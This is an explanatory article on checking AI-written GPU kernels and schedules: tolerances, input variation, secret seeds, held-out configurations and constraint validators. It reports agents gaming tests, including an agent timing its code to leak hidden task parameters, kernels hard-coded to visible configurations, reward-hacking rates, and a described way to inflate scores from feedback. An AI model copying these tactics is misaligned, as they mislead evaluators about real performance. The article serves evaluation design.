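A few problems have no sensible tolerance. Du and colleagues found two complete networks in KernelBench for which PyTorch's own 32-bit output differs from its 64-bit output by more than the benchmark allows. Values in one reach 10²⁰. A correct candidate could fail either problem by chance, so an evaluator should drop both.

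### Fitting a tolerance to correct runs

An evaluator can set a tolerance by measuring how much the outputs of correct programs differ from the reference, instead of deriving it. Sarkar (2026), in *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels*, recorded the largest error in each run of a correct kernel, measured against a 64-bit reference. For each operation and number format, he took the 95th percentile of these errors, multiplied it by 1.5 and used the result as atol.

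The fitted tolerances were usually much tighter than the hand-picked ones. For one 16-bit attention kernel, the absolute tolerance (atol) fell from 0.05 to 0.000023. Sarkar then compared the two sets of tolerances on 2,467 runs of seven deliberately faulty kernels. With the fitted tolerances, detections rose from 1,805 (73.2%) to 2,034 (82.4%), with the largest gains on softmax kernels whose faults show only at certain sizes. False rejects rose from 0 to 20 in 1,882 runs of correct kernels.

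Sarkar leaves testing on held-out runs to future work, so the false-reject count probably comes from the same runs that set the tolerances, and the trade-off may be worse than it looks. When Shi tried the method on later runs of correct kernels from three libraries, it rejected 32%, 31% and 41% of them. On inputs chosen to magnify rounding errors, it rejected at least 90%. These figures use PyTorch as the reference, but other versions of the fit, including some with a 64-bit reference, still rejected between 23% and 54%.

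A 16-bit reference, like the 32-bit loop, can be less accurate than the candidate, which is part of the problem with the PyTorch comparison. In one of Shi's examples, the exact answer is about 0.0014649. Liger-Kernel's program returned 0.0014648, while PyTorch returned 0.0018158.

Shi's own tool, numoracle, derives the tolerance instead. It repeats the calculation in 64-bit numbers and tracks an error bound through each operation, so every output number gets its own tolerance. On each of two GPUs, numoracle rejected none of 33,960 runs of correct kernels and harmless variants. On one of the GPUs, it caught 116 of 124 planted faults, while four fixed tolerances caught between 59 and 83.

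This takes more work, because someone has to write a reference of roughly 10 to 30 lines that states where the kernel rounds and to which format. An agent's kernel may also round in places the evaluator didn't expect, and on some extreme inputs the tool returns "inconclusive". But a fitted tolerance also takes work, since it needs a known-correct kernel for each operation. It can also fail when the inputs change, so I would only trust it on inputs like those used to fit it.

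### An audit of 2,638 accepted kernels

No tolerance can catch defects that have nothing to do with the size of an error. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026) describes a checker with twelve tests, called gates, several of which need no tolerance. One gate scatters infinities and NaNs ("not a number", the result of operations such as 0/0) through the input, and the candidate kernel must return NaNs and infinities in the same positions as the reference. Another runs the kernel five times on one input and requires identical bytes. Most of the other gates use tolerances derived from rounding error, such as 4 · ε · √N times the output's scale for long sums. The checker also had to reject nineteen deliberately broken kernels.

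Shah and Shrestha ran it on a public collection of kernels that language models had written to replace PyTorch code. From 8,920 entries they selected operations such as matrix multiplication, softmax and sums. They kept kernels with a recorded speedup and an input they could vary, and removed those that failed because of the compiler or test setup, which left 2,638. The collection has no separate record of correctness, so they treated a recorded speedup as evidence that its creators' own checks had accepted the kernel.

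Of these kernels, 1,639 (62.1%) failed at least one gate or failed to run, and 1,043 (39.5%) failed in a way that doesn't depend on a tolerance. KernelBench's original check accepted 1,487 kernels that the new checker rejected, and rejected only 14 that the new checker accepted. After KernelBench's 32-bit tolerance was tightened to 0.0001, its check still accepted 1,263 of the 1,487.

| What the gate tests | Kernels that failed | Share of kernels the gate applied to |
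|---|---|---|
| NaNs and infinities match the reference's | 868 | 34.2% |
| Correct on varied and extreme inputs | 608 | 23.6% |
| Correct at other input dimensions | 420 | 18.1% |
| Keeps a 32-bit running total for 16-bit inputs | 352 | 13.8% |
| Reordered sums stay within the √N bound | 351 | 13.7% |
| Correct in 32-bit and both 16-bit formats | 287 | 11.3% |
| Treats numbers extremely close to zero as the reference does | 238 | 9.3% |
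| Correct on an input that exposes a bad order of addition | 136 | 5.3% |
| Same output on every repeat | 126 | 4.9% |
| Output stays on the same device as the input | 45 | 1.8% |

The other two gates, for gradients and hardware limits, had nothing to test in this collection.

### Whether the failures matter

Most of the 39.5% comes from the NaN and infinity gate. Without that gate, the figure drops to 229 kernels, or 8.7%, and the share of kernels that fail at least one check drops from 62.1% to 42.9%.

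It is easy to write a ReLU that wrongly turns NaN into 0. ReLU takes the larger of x and 0, and the usual GPU instruction for taking the larger of two numbers ignores a NaN. PyTorch's ReLU matches this version on every ordinary number but returns NaN when x is NaN.

Shah and Shrestha argue that a kernel should pass on a NaN whenever its reference does. Each kernel is supposed to be a drop-in replacement for a particular piece of PyTorch code, so returning an ordinary number where that code returns a NaN changes the behaviour. They add that NaNs help people find bugs. During development, two separate bugs made their own kernels produce NaNs or infinities, and they noticed both because the kernels passed the bad values on. They acknowledge that many users might not care about the difference, since a NaN in the input usually means that something has already gone wrong, and a kernel's author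 may never have meant to handle one.

The reply is convincing for training, where a hidden NaN can let a damaged run continue for days. It is weaker for someone running a finished model on inputs they have already checked. Ignoring NaNs also saves very little time, so many of these kernels probably have real speedups on ordinary inputs. Other defects cause the speedup. One matrix multiplication kernel in the audit had a recorded speedup of 4.04× because it returned the same block of memory on every call, which could overwrite a result the caller still needed.

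The 8.7% leaves out wrong values that can be detected only with a tolerance, so it isn't an estimate of how many kernels are wrong either. The 42.9% includes those values, but it also counts kernels that fail only at dimensions other than the task's, and Zhang and colleagues would allow those kernels.

Shah and Shrestha traced 31 of the disputed kernels by hand. They judged 16 to be broken outright and 8 to have real errors that depend on the tolerance, and they set aside 7 as out of scope. They chose the sample to cover every type of failure, so these proportions can't be extended to all 1,487, but the disputed group does include both broken kernels and kernels with tolerance-dependent errors.

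The results were milder in a second collection, of 213 kernels from Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer. Of these, 43 (20.2%) failed for reasons other than number format, mostly because they didn't work at other dimensions. Only one returned wrong values on varied inputs, and none of the 43 failed the NaN gate. The most common defect in the main audit may therefore be much rarer in kernels from other systems.

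*KernelMutate* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that scope matters just as much in its own audit of 838 published kernels. A test with five random inputs accepted 548 of them. In broader tests, 136 of those 548 failed with 32-bit numbers and another 362 failed only with 16-bit numbers. Nearly all of the 362 didn't run on 16-bit inputs, which their publishers had mostly never promised to support. The failure rate among accepted kernels is therefore 25% if only 32-bit numbers are in scope and 91% if 16-bit numbers are too.

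Even some of the 32-bit failures are debatable. One kernel added 10⁻¹² before taking a reciprocal square root, which changed where infinities appeared in the output. Li and colleagues also ran their full set of tests on 16 kernels that a third party had labelled correct. The tests flagged seven, all on inputs near the largest number the format can hold.

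## Choosing test inputs the agent cannot anticipate

However well an evaluator sets the tolerance, a checker can only reject wrong answers on inputs it tries. Suppose a fault shows on a fraction q of the possible test inputs. One random test misses it with probability 1 − q, and n independent tests all miss it with probability

(1 − q)ⁿ

If a fault shows on 1% of inputs, five tests miss it 95% of the time and 300 tests miss it 5% of the time. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance of catching a fault that shows on a fraction q of inputs takes about 3/q tests, so a fault that shows on one input in 10,000 needs about 30,000 tests.

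KernelBench's five tests can catch more faults than this arithmetic suggests, because each input is a large grid of numbers. The ReLU input holds 1.6 billion of them, so a kernel that went wrong on one value in a million would almost certainly fail the first test. But all five inputs have the same dimensions, so they amount to a single test for any fault that depends on the dimensions. q can also be zero, as it was for GPT-5.5's ReLU shortcut. The shortcut was wrong only on negative numbers, which the generator never produced, so no number of extra tests would have caught it. Widening the range of inputs often helps more than drawing extra ones from the same range.

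### Changing the values

KernelBench-Verified adds hidden tests with a wider range of input values. Zhang and colleagues run each candidate on the original random inputs, then on the same inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1, and the candidate has to pass all four tests. Larger numbers can make exponentials overflow and increase the errors in long sums. Numbers near zero expose faults such as dividing by a tiny variance, and negative numbers expose code that assumes positive ones. Multiplication leaves zeros unchanged, so a triangular or sparse matrix keeps its structure.

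These tests also catch what look like honest mistakes. One GPT-5.5 kernel computed a variance as the average of the squares minus the square of the average. This needs only one pass through the data, but when the two numbers are nearly equal, subtracting them can lose most of their significant digits. The kernel's error was below 0.0001 on the original inputs, but 0.236 when they were multiplied by 3 and 0.089 when they were multiplied by 0.01.

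Negating the inputs caught the most failures for every model. The original inputs mostly lie between 0 and 1, and many neural network operations treat negative numbers differently from positive ones, so a kernel can skip the negative case and still pass the original test. Only about 30% of the failures that negation caught also showed up when Zhang and colleagues rescaled the inputs.

The hidden tests alone affected 29 of the 250 problems (11.6%), and the hidden tests and the faster baseline both affected another six. A problem counts as affected by the hidden tests if at least one of the seven models wrote a kernel that passed the original test but failed a hidden one, so 11.6% is not the failure rate of any single model. Of the 29 problems, 26 are single operations, where shortcuts are easiest.

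Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model could anticipate four fixed transformations. Some wrong programs already pass them. For example, one problem averages a loss over a grid of 32,768 by 32,768 predictions, with a target of +1 or −1 for each column. Kimi K2.6's kernel ran 8.3 times faster than PyTorch but applied the targets to the rows instead. It passes because the two averages are almost the same when the predictions and targets are random, whatever their scale or sign.

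A small input with some structure would expose the error. The loss for a prediction p and target t is 1 − p·t, or zero if that is negative. If two rows of predictions are both (1, 0) and the targets are +1 and −1, applying the targets to the columns gives losses of 0, 1, 0 and 1, which average 0.5, while applying them to the rows gives 0, 1, 2 and 1, which average 1.

Some benchmark tasks accept a program that ignores its input. Budanaz and colleagues found 18 tasks that had done so when they adapted existing benchmarks for HPCAgent-Bench. On 14 KernelBench problems, such a program still passes all four of KernelBench-Verified's distributions, presumably because the correct output hardly changes between inputs. An evaluator can detect this problem before testing any agent by submitting the reference's output for one input as the answer to another. If the checker accepts it, the test needs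 different inputs.

### Awkward sizes

Some faults appear only at certain sizes. A GPU kernel usually processes a row of numbers in blocks, often a power of two wide, and has to fill the unused places when the row doesn't fit exactly. Softmax takes the exponential of each number and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, so the filler should be minus infinity, whose exponential is 0. If the kernel uses 0 as the filler, each unused place adds 1 to the sum. A row of three zeros in a block of four then gives 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 instead of 1/3, 1/3, 1/3. The fault doesn't appear with a row of 256 numbers, because the row fills its block.

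Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, planted this fault in a working kernel. The kernel then failed none of 10 tests at regular sizes, 6 of 10 at boundary sizes and 13 of 30 at a random mixture of sizes. At that last rate, five random tests would miss the fault 6% of the time. For one dimension, Sarkar recommends sizes of 1, 3, 7, 256 and 1,025, which include a single item, odd numbers and a number just past a power of two. Without the boundary sizes, his tests caught none of the size-dependent faults. He wrote the faulty kernels himself, so the results don't show how often language models make these mistakes.

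Zhang and colleagues keep every input at its original size, because fast GPU code often depends on knowing the size in advance. One GPT-5.5 kernel runs 2.2 times faster than PyTorch partly because its main loop always covers 64 channels, the number in the task. This fixed count lets the compiler write out all 64 steps and keep intermediate values in the processor's fastest storage. Zhang and colleagues consider this ordinary engineering that would be penalized if they tested at other sizes.

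They also point out that changing the size can hide a shortcut that, like the ReLU one, applies only at the exact test dimensions. This is a good reason to test the original size as well as others.

The argument about engineering depends on who will use the kernel. Someone who only runs that 64-channel network loses nothing. But the kernel also accepts larger networks and ignores every channel after the 64th, so a user who enlarges the network gets wrong numbers and no error message. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent declare which sizes its program supports, require an error for all others, and test many sizes within the declared range. In HPCAgent-Bench, the task sets the range instead. Each test draws its sizes from that range and its values from a uniform, normal or lognormal distribution, so a program written for one size will usually fail.

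### Secret seeds and a readable generator

A random number generator starts from a seed, and the same seed always produces the same inputs. An agent that knows the seed can work out the test inputs and store the answers. Even if the seed is secret, an agent that can submit many versions against the same inputs will gradually learn what scores well on them.

HPCAgent-Bench uses two secret seeds. While the agent works, it can call a score tool, which tests its program on inputs from the first seed and by default returns only the speedup. The final grade uses inputs from the second seed. Budanaz and colleagues recommend allowing unlimited calls to the score tool but only one final submission.

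An agent running Qwen3.8-27B found a way to extract hidden information from the reported speedup alone. Its task was to update each number in a list using the number K places earlier, and the best method depends on K. The agent submitted code that paused for a time calculated from K and the length of the list, so that it could work out both from the speedup. This gained it nothing, because the final grade used new inputs, and its final program ran at about the baseline's speed.

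Secret seeds don't help when the agent can read the generator and the generator is too narrow. In another task, the program had to find the first number in a list above some threshold. The generator always placed the only such number between 40% and 70% of the way along, though the task didn't require this. Twelve final programs searched that stretch first and the rest of the list only if they found nothing. They gave the right answer for every seed, but returned the wrong number if a number before that stretch also exceeded the threshold.

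Of the twelve programs that used the trick, Qwen3.8-27B wrote seven and Kimi-K2.7 wrote five. None of OSS-120B's 15 programs used it. Budanaz and colleagues then graded with a second generator, which the agents could not read and which always placed an earlier match in the list. Of the 84 programs they graded on this task, 35 failed, 33 of them because of the earlier match. In a later set of runs with the new generator, all seven programs were correct and still 2.6 to 56 times faster than the baseline.

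A written description can tell an agent which inputs are valid without revealing patterns in the generated inputs. Zhang and colleagues removed the test inputs and dimensions from KernelBench's prompt for four kernels whose shortcuts had passed the hidden tests, and none of the shortcuts worked in the new versions. However, without the dimensions, the agent can no longer tune its code to the input size.

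### Speedups that disappear on a new configuration

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) tested whether agents' speedups carry over to a configuration the agents have not tried, meaning a different choice of settings such as the input size, the kind of arithmetic or the distribution of the data. The study used 22 GPU tasks for Apple processors, ten from scientific computing and twelve from cryptography. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each started from a working kernel and revised it over 10 to 15 rounds. After each round, the model received the kernel's speed and correctness on the visible configurations, usually three, and the search kept the new version only if its score had improved.

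The cryptography instructions required the models to treat settings such as sizes and moduli as values that could change from run to run, and nobody told the models to game the test. After the last round, Gallego ran the final kernel on one configuration held out from the feedback.

In 53 of 65 runs, the final kernel was at least 5% faster than the starting kernel on the visible configurations. Of these 53 kernels, 16 (30%) failed on the held-out configuration. Ten were slower than the starting kernel, four ran at about the same speed and two gave wrong answers. The other 37 kept a speedup of at least 5%, some after a large change in the task. One GPT-5.5 kernel was 46 times faster on the visible configurations and still 27.2 times faster on the held-out configuration, which used a different number system.

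| What happened | Wins | Example | Visible speedup | Held-out speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The kernel was tuned for the visible configurations and slow elsewhere | 9 | Opus 4.7, sumcheck | 8.14× | 0.90× |
| Code that never ran during the search was wrong | 2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, lookup argument | 36.5× | Wrong answer |
| The method suited only the visible sizes or data | 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, bucket sorting | 6.87× | 1.02× |
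| The held-out configuration left no room for improvement | 2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Goldilocks transform | 1.40× | 1.01× |
| The task description gave away the held-out configuration | 4, all among the 37 passes | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Keccak hashing | 10.4× | 15.7× |

The sumcheck task is one step of a cryptographic proof, and the amount of computation it takes depends on a number called the degree. Every visible configuration had degree 2. Opus 4.7 wrote a hand-tuned code path for degree 2, which it described as "the benchmark case", and left a slow general loop for everything else. The held-out configuration had degree 3 and a different number system.

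It is debatable whether this is gaming, since programmers tune common cases all the time. If a user's original running time were split evenly between the two kinds of configuration, this kernel would still make the whole workload about 1.6 times faster. But the 8.14× figure would mislead anyone who expected it to apply generally.

In another of the nine cases, Opus 4.7 rewrote a multiplication routine without adding a special path. The kernel was 2.10 times faster on the visible configurations, where each thread used three copies of the routine. The held-out configuration needed fifteen copies, which overflowed the processor's fastest storage, and the speedup fell to 0.34×, a slowdown. That configuration did not appear in the model's reasoning.

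Gemini's kernel gave a wrong answer because a constant of about nine billion was off by 5. The kernel used that constant only for a number system that never came up during the search, so the feedback could not reveal the mistake. The other wrong kernel, by Opus 4.7, had a 10.6× speedup on a sampling task in 8, 16 or 32 dimensions. It used the 32-dimensional code for any other number of dimensions, so it failed at 24.

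The bucket task distributes points among thousands of buckets. The visible data spread them evenly, and Gemini's kernel used a single thread for each bucket. In the held-out data, about 38% of the points went to one bucket, so one thread did much of the work while the others waited. Opus 4.7's kernel relied on a similar assumption, and its speedup fell from 8.36× to 1.18×, which still counted as a pass.

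The two cases with no room for improvement are benign, because their held-out inputs already ran close to the memory-bandwidth limit and even an excellent kernel could not have been much faster. Without these two cases, 14 of the 53 wins failed, or 26%.

The total is more reliable than the split between types. Claude Fable 5 classified the cases from the code and measurements, and a second AI grader chose the same type in 15 of 21 cases. The two graders agreed in 18 of the 21 on whether the case was benign. Gallego also ran each model only once per task, on one kind of chip. When he repeated the sumcheck run, Opus 4.7 wrote no special path for degree 2, but it tuned the arithmetic for only one number system, and the held-out speedup was again 0.89×. A repeat of the multiplication task produced no speedup, so there was none that could disappear on the held-out configuration.

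### Removing the disclosed details

Three of Gallego's task descriptions named the held-out configuration by mistake. The one for Keccak, a method for computing digital fingerprints of data, gave the exact settings of the held-out variant, and Gemini wrote a fast path for those settings. The held-out score therefore showed that Gemini could follow the description, but gave little evidence of whether its kernel would work well on other variants.

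To find out whether the disclosure caused this, Gallego reran the three tasks with all three models, once with the original descriptions and once with the details removed. With the details, four of the nine kernels had a special path for the held-out configuration. All four paths disappeared when the details were removed. One other kernel gained a path for a held-out setting, but this was a standard fingerprint length that GPT-5.5 could have known, and the kernel handled the other lengths equally well.

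The effect on speed is less clear. Seven of the nine kernels passed the held-out test with the details and eight passed without them. On one task, removing the details cut GPT-5.5's held-out speedup from 2.31× to 0.68×, and Gallego concludes that the disclosure had hidden a failure. But on the same task, Gemini's speedup rose from 0.54× to 2.17×, and Opus 4.7 went from a wrong answer to 2.29×. Gemini had also scored 3.96× in an earlier run with the original description, so single runs on this task vary too much to show an effect on speed. The experiment is better evidence that models write code for the configurations the description names.

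Deleting details also doesn't help if the model can guess them. Cryptographic standards use a short list of well-known settings, and a model can write a fast path for each. Gallego recommends held-out configurations that nobody could list in advance, such as unusual sizes or a different distribution of data. On two of the scientific tasks, grids 192 and 1,536 cells wide exposed GPT-5.5 kernels with special paths for powers of two, which a test with a 512-cell-wide grid might have missed.

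Held-out tests should measure speed as well as correctness. Eight of the nine kernels tuned for visible configurations were correct on the held-out configuration but ran slower than the starting kernel. KernelBench-Verified would miss such slowdowns because Zhang and colleagues time candidates only on the original inputs. One of GPT-5.5's kernels multiplies the numbers along each row, stops once the running product rounds to zero, and leaves zeros in the rest of the row. The output is correct for any finite inputs, but the 4.3× speedup depends on the test data. With random numbers between 0 and 1, the product rounds to zero within about 150 steps of a 32,768-number row, whereas a row of ones would require all 32,768 steps.

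Reading the code can catch some of this before any held-out test. Gallego found that a simple text search for branches on configuration values flagged every kernel with an explicit special path, but it could not find the overflowing multiplication routine. In ordinary programming tasks, reading the code may work better than held-out tests. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) made it possible for agents to cheat by storing the expected answers or editing the test files. A language model that read the code was highly effective at spotting clear cases, and held-out tests added very little. Their goal was to detect cheating, but an evaluator of speedups also has to reject honest mistakes.

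### How feedback inflates a score

The longer an agent works against the same tests, the more its score can drift from real performance. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, gave agents one set of tests to work with and hid another. On KernelBench, 73.8% of the optimisations improved the visible score but not the hidden one, as did 46.8% on ALE-Bench, a collection of algorithm contest problems. The share rose from 26.4% at 10 steps of optimisation to 57.8% at 100. Zhao and colleagues call all of these cases reward hacking, but Gallego's benign cases suggest that some may have had no room to improve on the hidden tests. Prompting the agents to criticise their own work cut the KernelBench figure by 17 to 19 percentage points in some set-ups, but did not consistently help on ALE-Bench.

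Gallego gives a mathematical limit on this inflation. Suppose a program's score is its average over N randomly chosen test instances, and B is the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores. Even with no feedback, the random choice of instances can move the average by up to roughly B/√N. An agent with feedback can try several programs and keep one that scored well by chance.

Feedback limits how many programs the agent can choose between. One yes-or-no answer is one bit, and k bits can steer the search to at most 2ᵏ different endings. The luckiest of 2ᵏ programs typically beats its true average by about √k times the ordinary error, so the possible inflation grows as

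B · √(k/N)

Four times as much feedback doubles the possible inflation, and four times as many test instances halve it. More exactly, with 95% confidence, the measured score exceeds the true one by at most

B · √(((k + 1) · ln 2 + 3) / (2N))

Suppose an agent works for ten rounds and learns after each one only whether its new program beat the old, so k is 10. With three test instances, the formula allows the measured score to be inflated by up to 1.33B. That is more than the whole range of scores, so the formula gives no guarantee. Limiting the inflation to a tenth of the range would take about 530 instances.

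Gallego's own search returned three speeds per round. If each speed counts as a 64-bit number, ten rounds return 1,920 bits, and the same guarantee would take about 67,000 instances. Fewer would probably be enough, since the last digits of a timing are mostly noise.

An agent could come close to the limit if its program can recognise groups of test instances. It submits a version that is faster on one group and equally slower on another, then checks whether the score went up. If it did, the test contains more instances from the first group, and the agent keeps favouring that group. Otherwise, it favours the second. The agent repeats this for several pairs of groups and combines the choices that scored better. The final program is no better on average, but it is faster on the groups with more instances in the test. In a simulation with 48 instances in 12 groups, six such comparisons raised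 the score by about 14 points out of 100.

The formula compares the test instances with the distribution they came from, so it does not cover inputs outside that distribution, such as negative numbers in the ReLU test.

Generating the final inputs from a second secret seed prevents the agent from learning about them through feedback. The evaluator could instead give no feedback, but Budanaz and colleagues found that this makes agents perform worse. In two sets of 40 kernels, agents without the score tool wrote programs that ran at 81% and 86% of the speed of those written with it.

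## Checking schedules and other answers against the problem's rules

Most scheduling, routing and packing problems, like the school timetable, have many right answers, so the evaluator checks each answer against the problem's rules instead of comparing it with a single reference answer.

*ConstraintBench* (2026), a benchmark of 200 optimisation tasks, checks each answer in three steps. A program first reads the answer and checks for missing fields, negative quantities and items that don't exist in the problem. It then tests every constraint separately. Finally, it recomputes the objective (the quantity to minimise or maximise, such as cost) from the decisions in the answer, instead of using the value the model reports. An answer that breaks even one constraint counts as infeasible. Unreadable answers also count as infeasible, so a model gains nothing by returning them on hard tasks.

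*OR-License* (2026) tests agents on operations research, the mathematics of planning decisions such as schedules and routes. It also recomputes the objective, and it hides the checker from the agent. An agent that could read the checker could look for a rule the checker doesn't test.

Checking an answer against the problem's rules requires the problem and the answer, but not the program that found it. *Improved upper bounds for five IHTC-2024 benchmark instances* (2026) reports record solutions to five hospital scheduling problems. The solver's source code is not public, but the solution files are, so anyone can run them through the competition's official validator and get the same scores.

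### The job shop

In the job shop problem, a factory has to process a set of jobs on a set of machines. Each job is a fixed sequence of operations, and each operation runs without interruption on a particular machine for a given length of time. A schedule gives every operation a start time. The aim is to minimise the makespan, the time when the last operation ends.

A checker reads the jobs from the original instance file, which describes the problem, and confirms that:

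- every operation in the file appears in the schedule exactly once
- every operation is on the right machine and takes the right time
- no operation starts before the previous operation of its job has ended
- no two operations overlap on the same machine
- no operation starts before time 0

The checker then takes the latest end time as the makespan. The rule that nothing may start before time 0 is easy to forget. Without it, an agent could move a valid schedule with a makespan of 7 hours seven hours earlier and report a makespan of 0.

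Suppose job 1 needs machine A for 3 hours and then machine B for 2. Job 2 needs B for 2 hours and then A for 4. An agent submits two schedules:

| Operation | First schedule | Second schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Job 1 on A | 0–3 | 0–3 |
| Job 1 on B | 3–5 | 3–5 |
| Job 2 on B | 0–2 | 0–2 |
| Job 2 on A | 3–7 | 2–6 |
| Makespan | 7 | 6 |

The first schedule follows every rule. Job 2 starts on A just as job 1 leaves it, which doesn't count as an overlap. The second schedule breaks only the overlap rule, because both jobs are on A from time 2 to time 3. A checker without the overlap test would accept it as the better schedule.

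Even this small problem has six schedules of makespan 7 with whole-hour start times, because job 2 can start on B at 0 or 1 and job 1 can start on B at 3, 4 or 5. A checker that required start times to match a reference schedule would reject five of them.

Checking a schedule takes little computation even when the problem is huge. For each machine, the checker sorts the operations by start time and compares each one with the next. If 100 jobs each visit 1,000 machines once, that takes 99,000 comparisons, and checking the order within jobs takes another 99,900. A computer can do this in well under a second, while finding the best schedule may be infeasible.

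A schedule may have to satisfy hundreds of rules, and breaking one makes it infeasible. In *SCHEDBench* (2026), Sharma and Sharma gave language models 1,132 scheduling problems in plain English and didn't let them use a solver. GPT-5.5 produced valid schedules for 56% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.6 for 9%. GPT-5.5 did very well on job-shop problems, but only 4% of its schedules were valid on the hardest problems in one project-scheduling family.

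### Rejecting a claim without reading the schedule

The evaluator could have rejected the makespan of 6 without seeing the schedule. Machine A has to work for 3 + 4 = 7 hours, so no schedule can end before hour 7. Seven hours is a lower bound, a value that no valid answer can go below.

Taillard's *Benchmarks for basic scheduling problems* (1993) gives a formula for such a bound. For each machine, it adds the shortest time before any job can reach the machine, the machine's total work, and the shortest time any job still needs after leaving it. The lower bound is the largest of these sums or the length of the longest job, whichever is greater. In the example, job 1 can start on A at once and job 2 ends there, so A's sum is 0 + 7 + 0 = 7. If job 1 first had to spend an hour on a third machine, nothing could reach A before hour 1, and the bound would rise to 8.

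The bound can be too low to rule out a false claim. For the first job shop in Taillard's collection, the bound is 1,005, while the best possible makespan is 1,231. A claim of 1,100 would be false but would not contradict the bound, so the evaluator would need to see the schedule.

Lower bounds can also disprove old claims. ScheduleOpt's *JSPLib*, a public table of the best known job shop results, discusses a makespan of 665 that several sources credit to a 2002 thesis. The thesis reports 667 and mentions 665 only as a solution from the literature. OptalCP, a commercial solver, has since proved that no schedule can be shorter than 667, and ScheduleOpt suspects that the 665 came from a typing mistake.

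JSPLib treats a record as confirmed when a solver reaches the same value, rather than checking the record schedule directly. A match is good evidence that the value is attainable, but this method leaves out the records that no solver has matched, which most need checking.

### Agent-written solvers on unsolved problems

In *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances*, Albrecht, Frazzon and colleagues (2026) tested whether a coding agent could replace a commercial scheduling solver. They gave Claude models public problems, most of which had no proven optimum. The agents could use only open-source tools and code they wrote.

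The largest problem had 100 jobs, 1,000 machines and 100,000 operations. Its best known makespan was 533,080, from a three-hour OptalCP run, and its longest job gave a lower bound of 522,298. Fifteen of the 16 sessions without human help produced a valid schedule. The best session reached a makespan of 527,000 in 102 minutes and cost about $10.

In that session, the agent made little progress minimising the makespan directly. It then fixed a target makespan and gave every operation a window of permitted start times. For example, if a job takes 520,000 time units and the target is 530,000, each of its operations can start at most 10,000 units later than it would if the job never waited. When every operation stays inside its window, every job ends by the target. The program also kept each job's operations in order, so the only conflicts left to fix were overlaps on machines. It shifted operations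 until none overlapped, then lowered the target and started again.

Albrecht and colleagues later ran the same program for 30 minutes on 16 processor cores. It reached 525,515, which is 0.62% above the lower bound. The program also beat the best known makespan on the other nine problems of the same size and type.

This kind of search passes through many schedules that break the rules, so a bug in the overlap count could turn one of them into a false record. Albrecht and colleagues therefore used a separate checker for each type of problem instead of relying on the agents' own. The separate checkers shared no code with the solvers, and they rejected every deliberately corrupted schedule they were tested on. The researchers also compared each instance file with the original distribution and with independent copies, and published a script that rechecks every result.

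The agents also worked on flexible job shops, where an operation can use any of several eligible machines. One agent-written solver improved the best known result on 11 of 32 unsolved problems. In a third type of problem, two robots also have to carry the jobs between machines. An agent-written solver for this type improved the results on seven of the ten problems in the MKT set. On another set of 21, an approach based on the commercial solver CP Optimizer was better on 20 and equal on one.

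### Published records that no schedule can reach

Albrecht and colleagues had to check the published results before they could decide whether the robot results were records. They began with better lower bounds, because the older bounds ignored the time robots spend driving empty.

Suppose two robots have to carry ten jobs from a loading station to a machine five minutes away, where each job takes three minutes. The ten loaded trips take 50 minutes of driving, or 25 minutes per robot, and the older bound includes no other driving. But the jobs never return to the station, so the robots have to drive back empty at least eight times, which takes another 40 minutes. With 90 minutes of driving between them, at least one robot makes its last delivery at minute 45 or later, and that job still needs three minutes on the machine, so no schedule can end before minute 48.

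The full method applies this reasoning to all possible machine choices and robot routes. For the largest MKT problem, it raised the lower bound from 386.8 to 456, compared with a best schedule of 499.

A faulty lower bound would reject correct answers. Claude Opus 5.5 derived the lower bounds, and Albrecht and colleagues checked the proofs, rewrote the code independently and confirmed the results with two solvers. They also checked whether any valid schedule had a makespan below its bound, which would have shown that the bound was wrong. None of the 177 schedules that their checker had certified did.

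Eleven published makespans were below the new bounds, four of them in the MKT set. The table shows some of these, along with other doubtful records.

| Problem | Published makespan | Lower bound | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| MKT01 | 153 | 167 | Impossible |
| MKT04 | 213 and 225 | 235 | Both impossible |
| MKT05 | 251 | 285 | Impossible |
| MKT05 | 286 and 290 | 285 | Both schedules use an ineligible machine |
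| MKT02 | 122 | 120 | No published schedule to check |
| MKT07 | 243 | 228 | No published schedule to check |
| mt10xxxt | 872 | 963 | Impossible |
| mt10xyzt | 816 | 901 | Impossible |

Ten of the eleven impossible values came from one machine learning method, whose developers published no schedules. Two of them are too low even for the same problems without transport. ScheduleOpt's *FJSPLib*, a companion table for flexible job shops, lists the best possible makespans without transport as 918 for mt10xxxt and 847 for mt10xyzt, but the claimed values with transport are 872 and 816. Adding robot trips cannot shorten the best possible makespan, so both claimed values must be wrong.

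The impossible values may still be genuine results on different data, because Albrecht and colleagues show only that nobody can attain them on the instance files in circulation. The researchers who published 225 for MKT04 had also published lower bounds. Albrecht and colleagues could reproduce those bounds on their files for every problem except MKT03 and MKT04, so the original experiments on those two problems probably used other files.

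The two faulty MKT05 schedules have the makespans their publishers reported, and both makespans are above the lower bound. Only checking every operation against the list of eligible machines exposed the faults. The agent-written solver reached 286 on this problem, which ties with one of the faulty schedules, so counting that schedule would reduce the number of improved problems from seven to six.

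For MKT02 and MKT07, the published values are possible and slightly better than the agents' results. Albrecht and colleagues couldn't check the published values but still treated them as the records to beat. This choice is cautious because it can only make the agents look worse.

Recomputing the makespans showed that some had been reported too high and others too low. One team had reported 916 for its mt10xyzt schedule, but the true makespan was 901. This equals the lower bound, so the schedule was optimal. Another schedule left out a required robot trip of zero length. Including the trip raised the makespan from 1,261 to 1,263.

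### A rule missing from the check

*VERAS* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to schedule 36 surgeries. The hospital had only one robotic scope, so two surgeries that needed it could not overlap, even in different rooms. The agent left this rule out of both its program and the check it wrote for itself, so its schedule passed that check but failed the benchmark's independent one.

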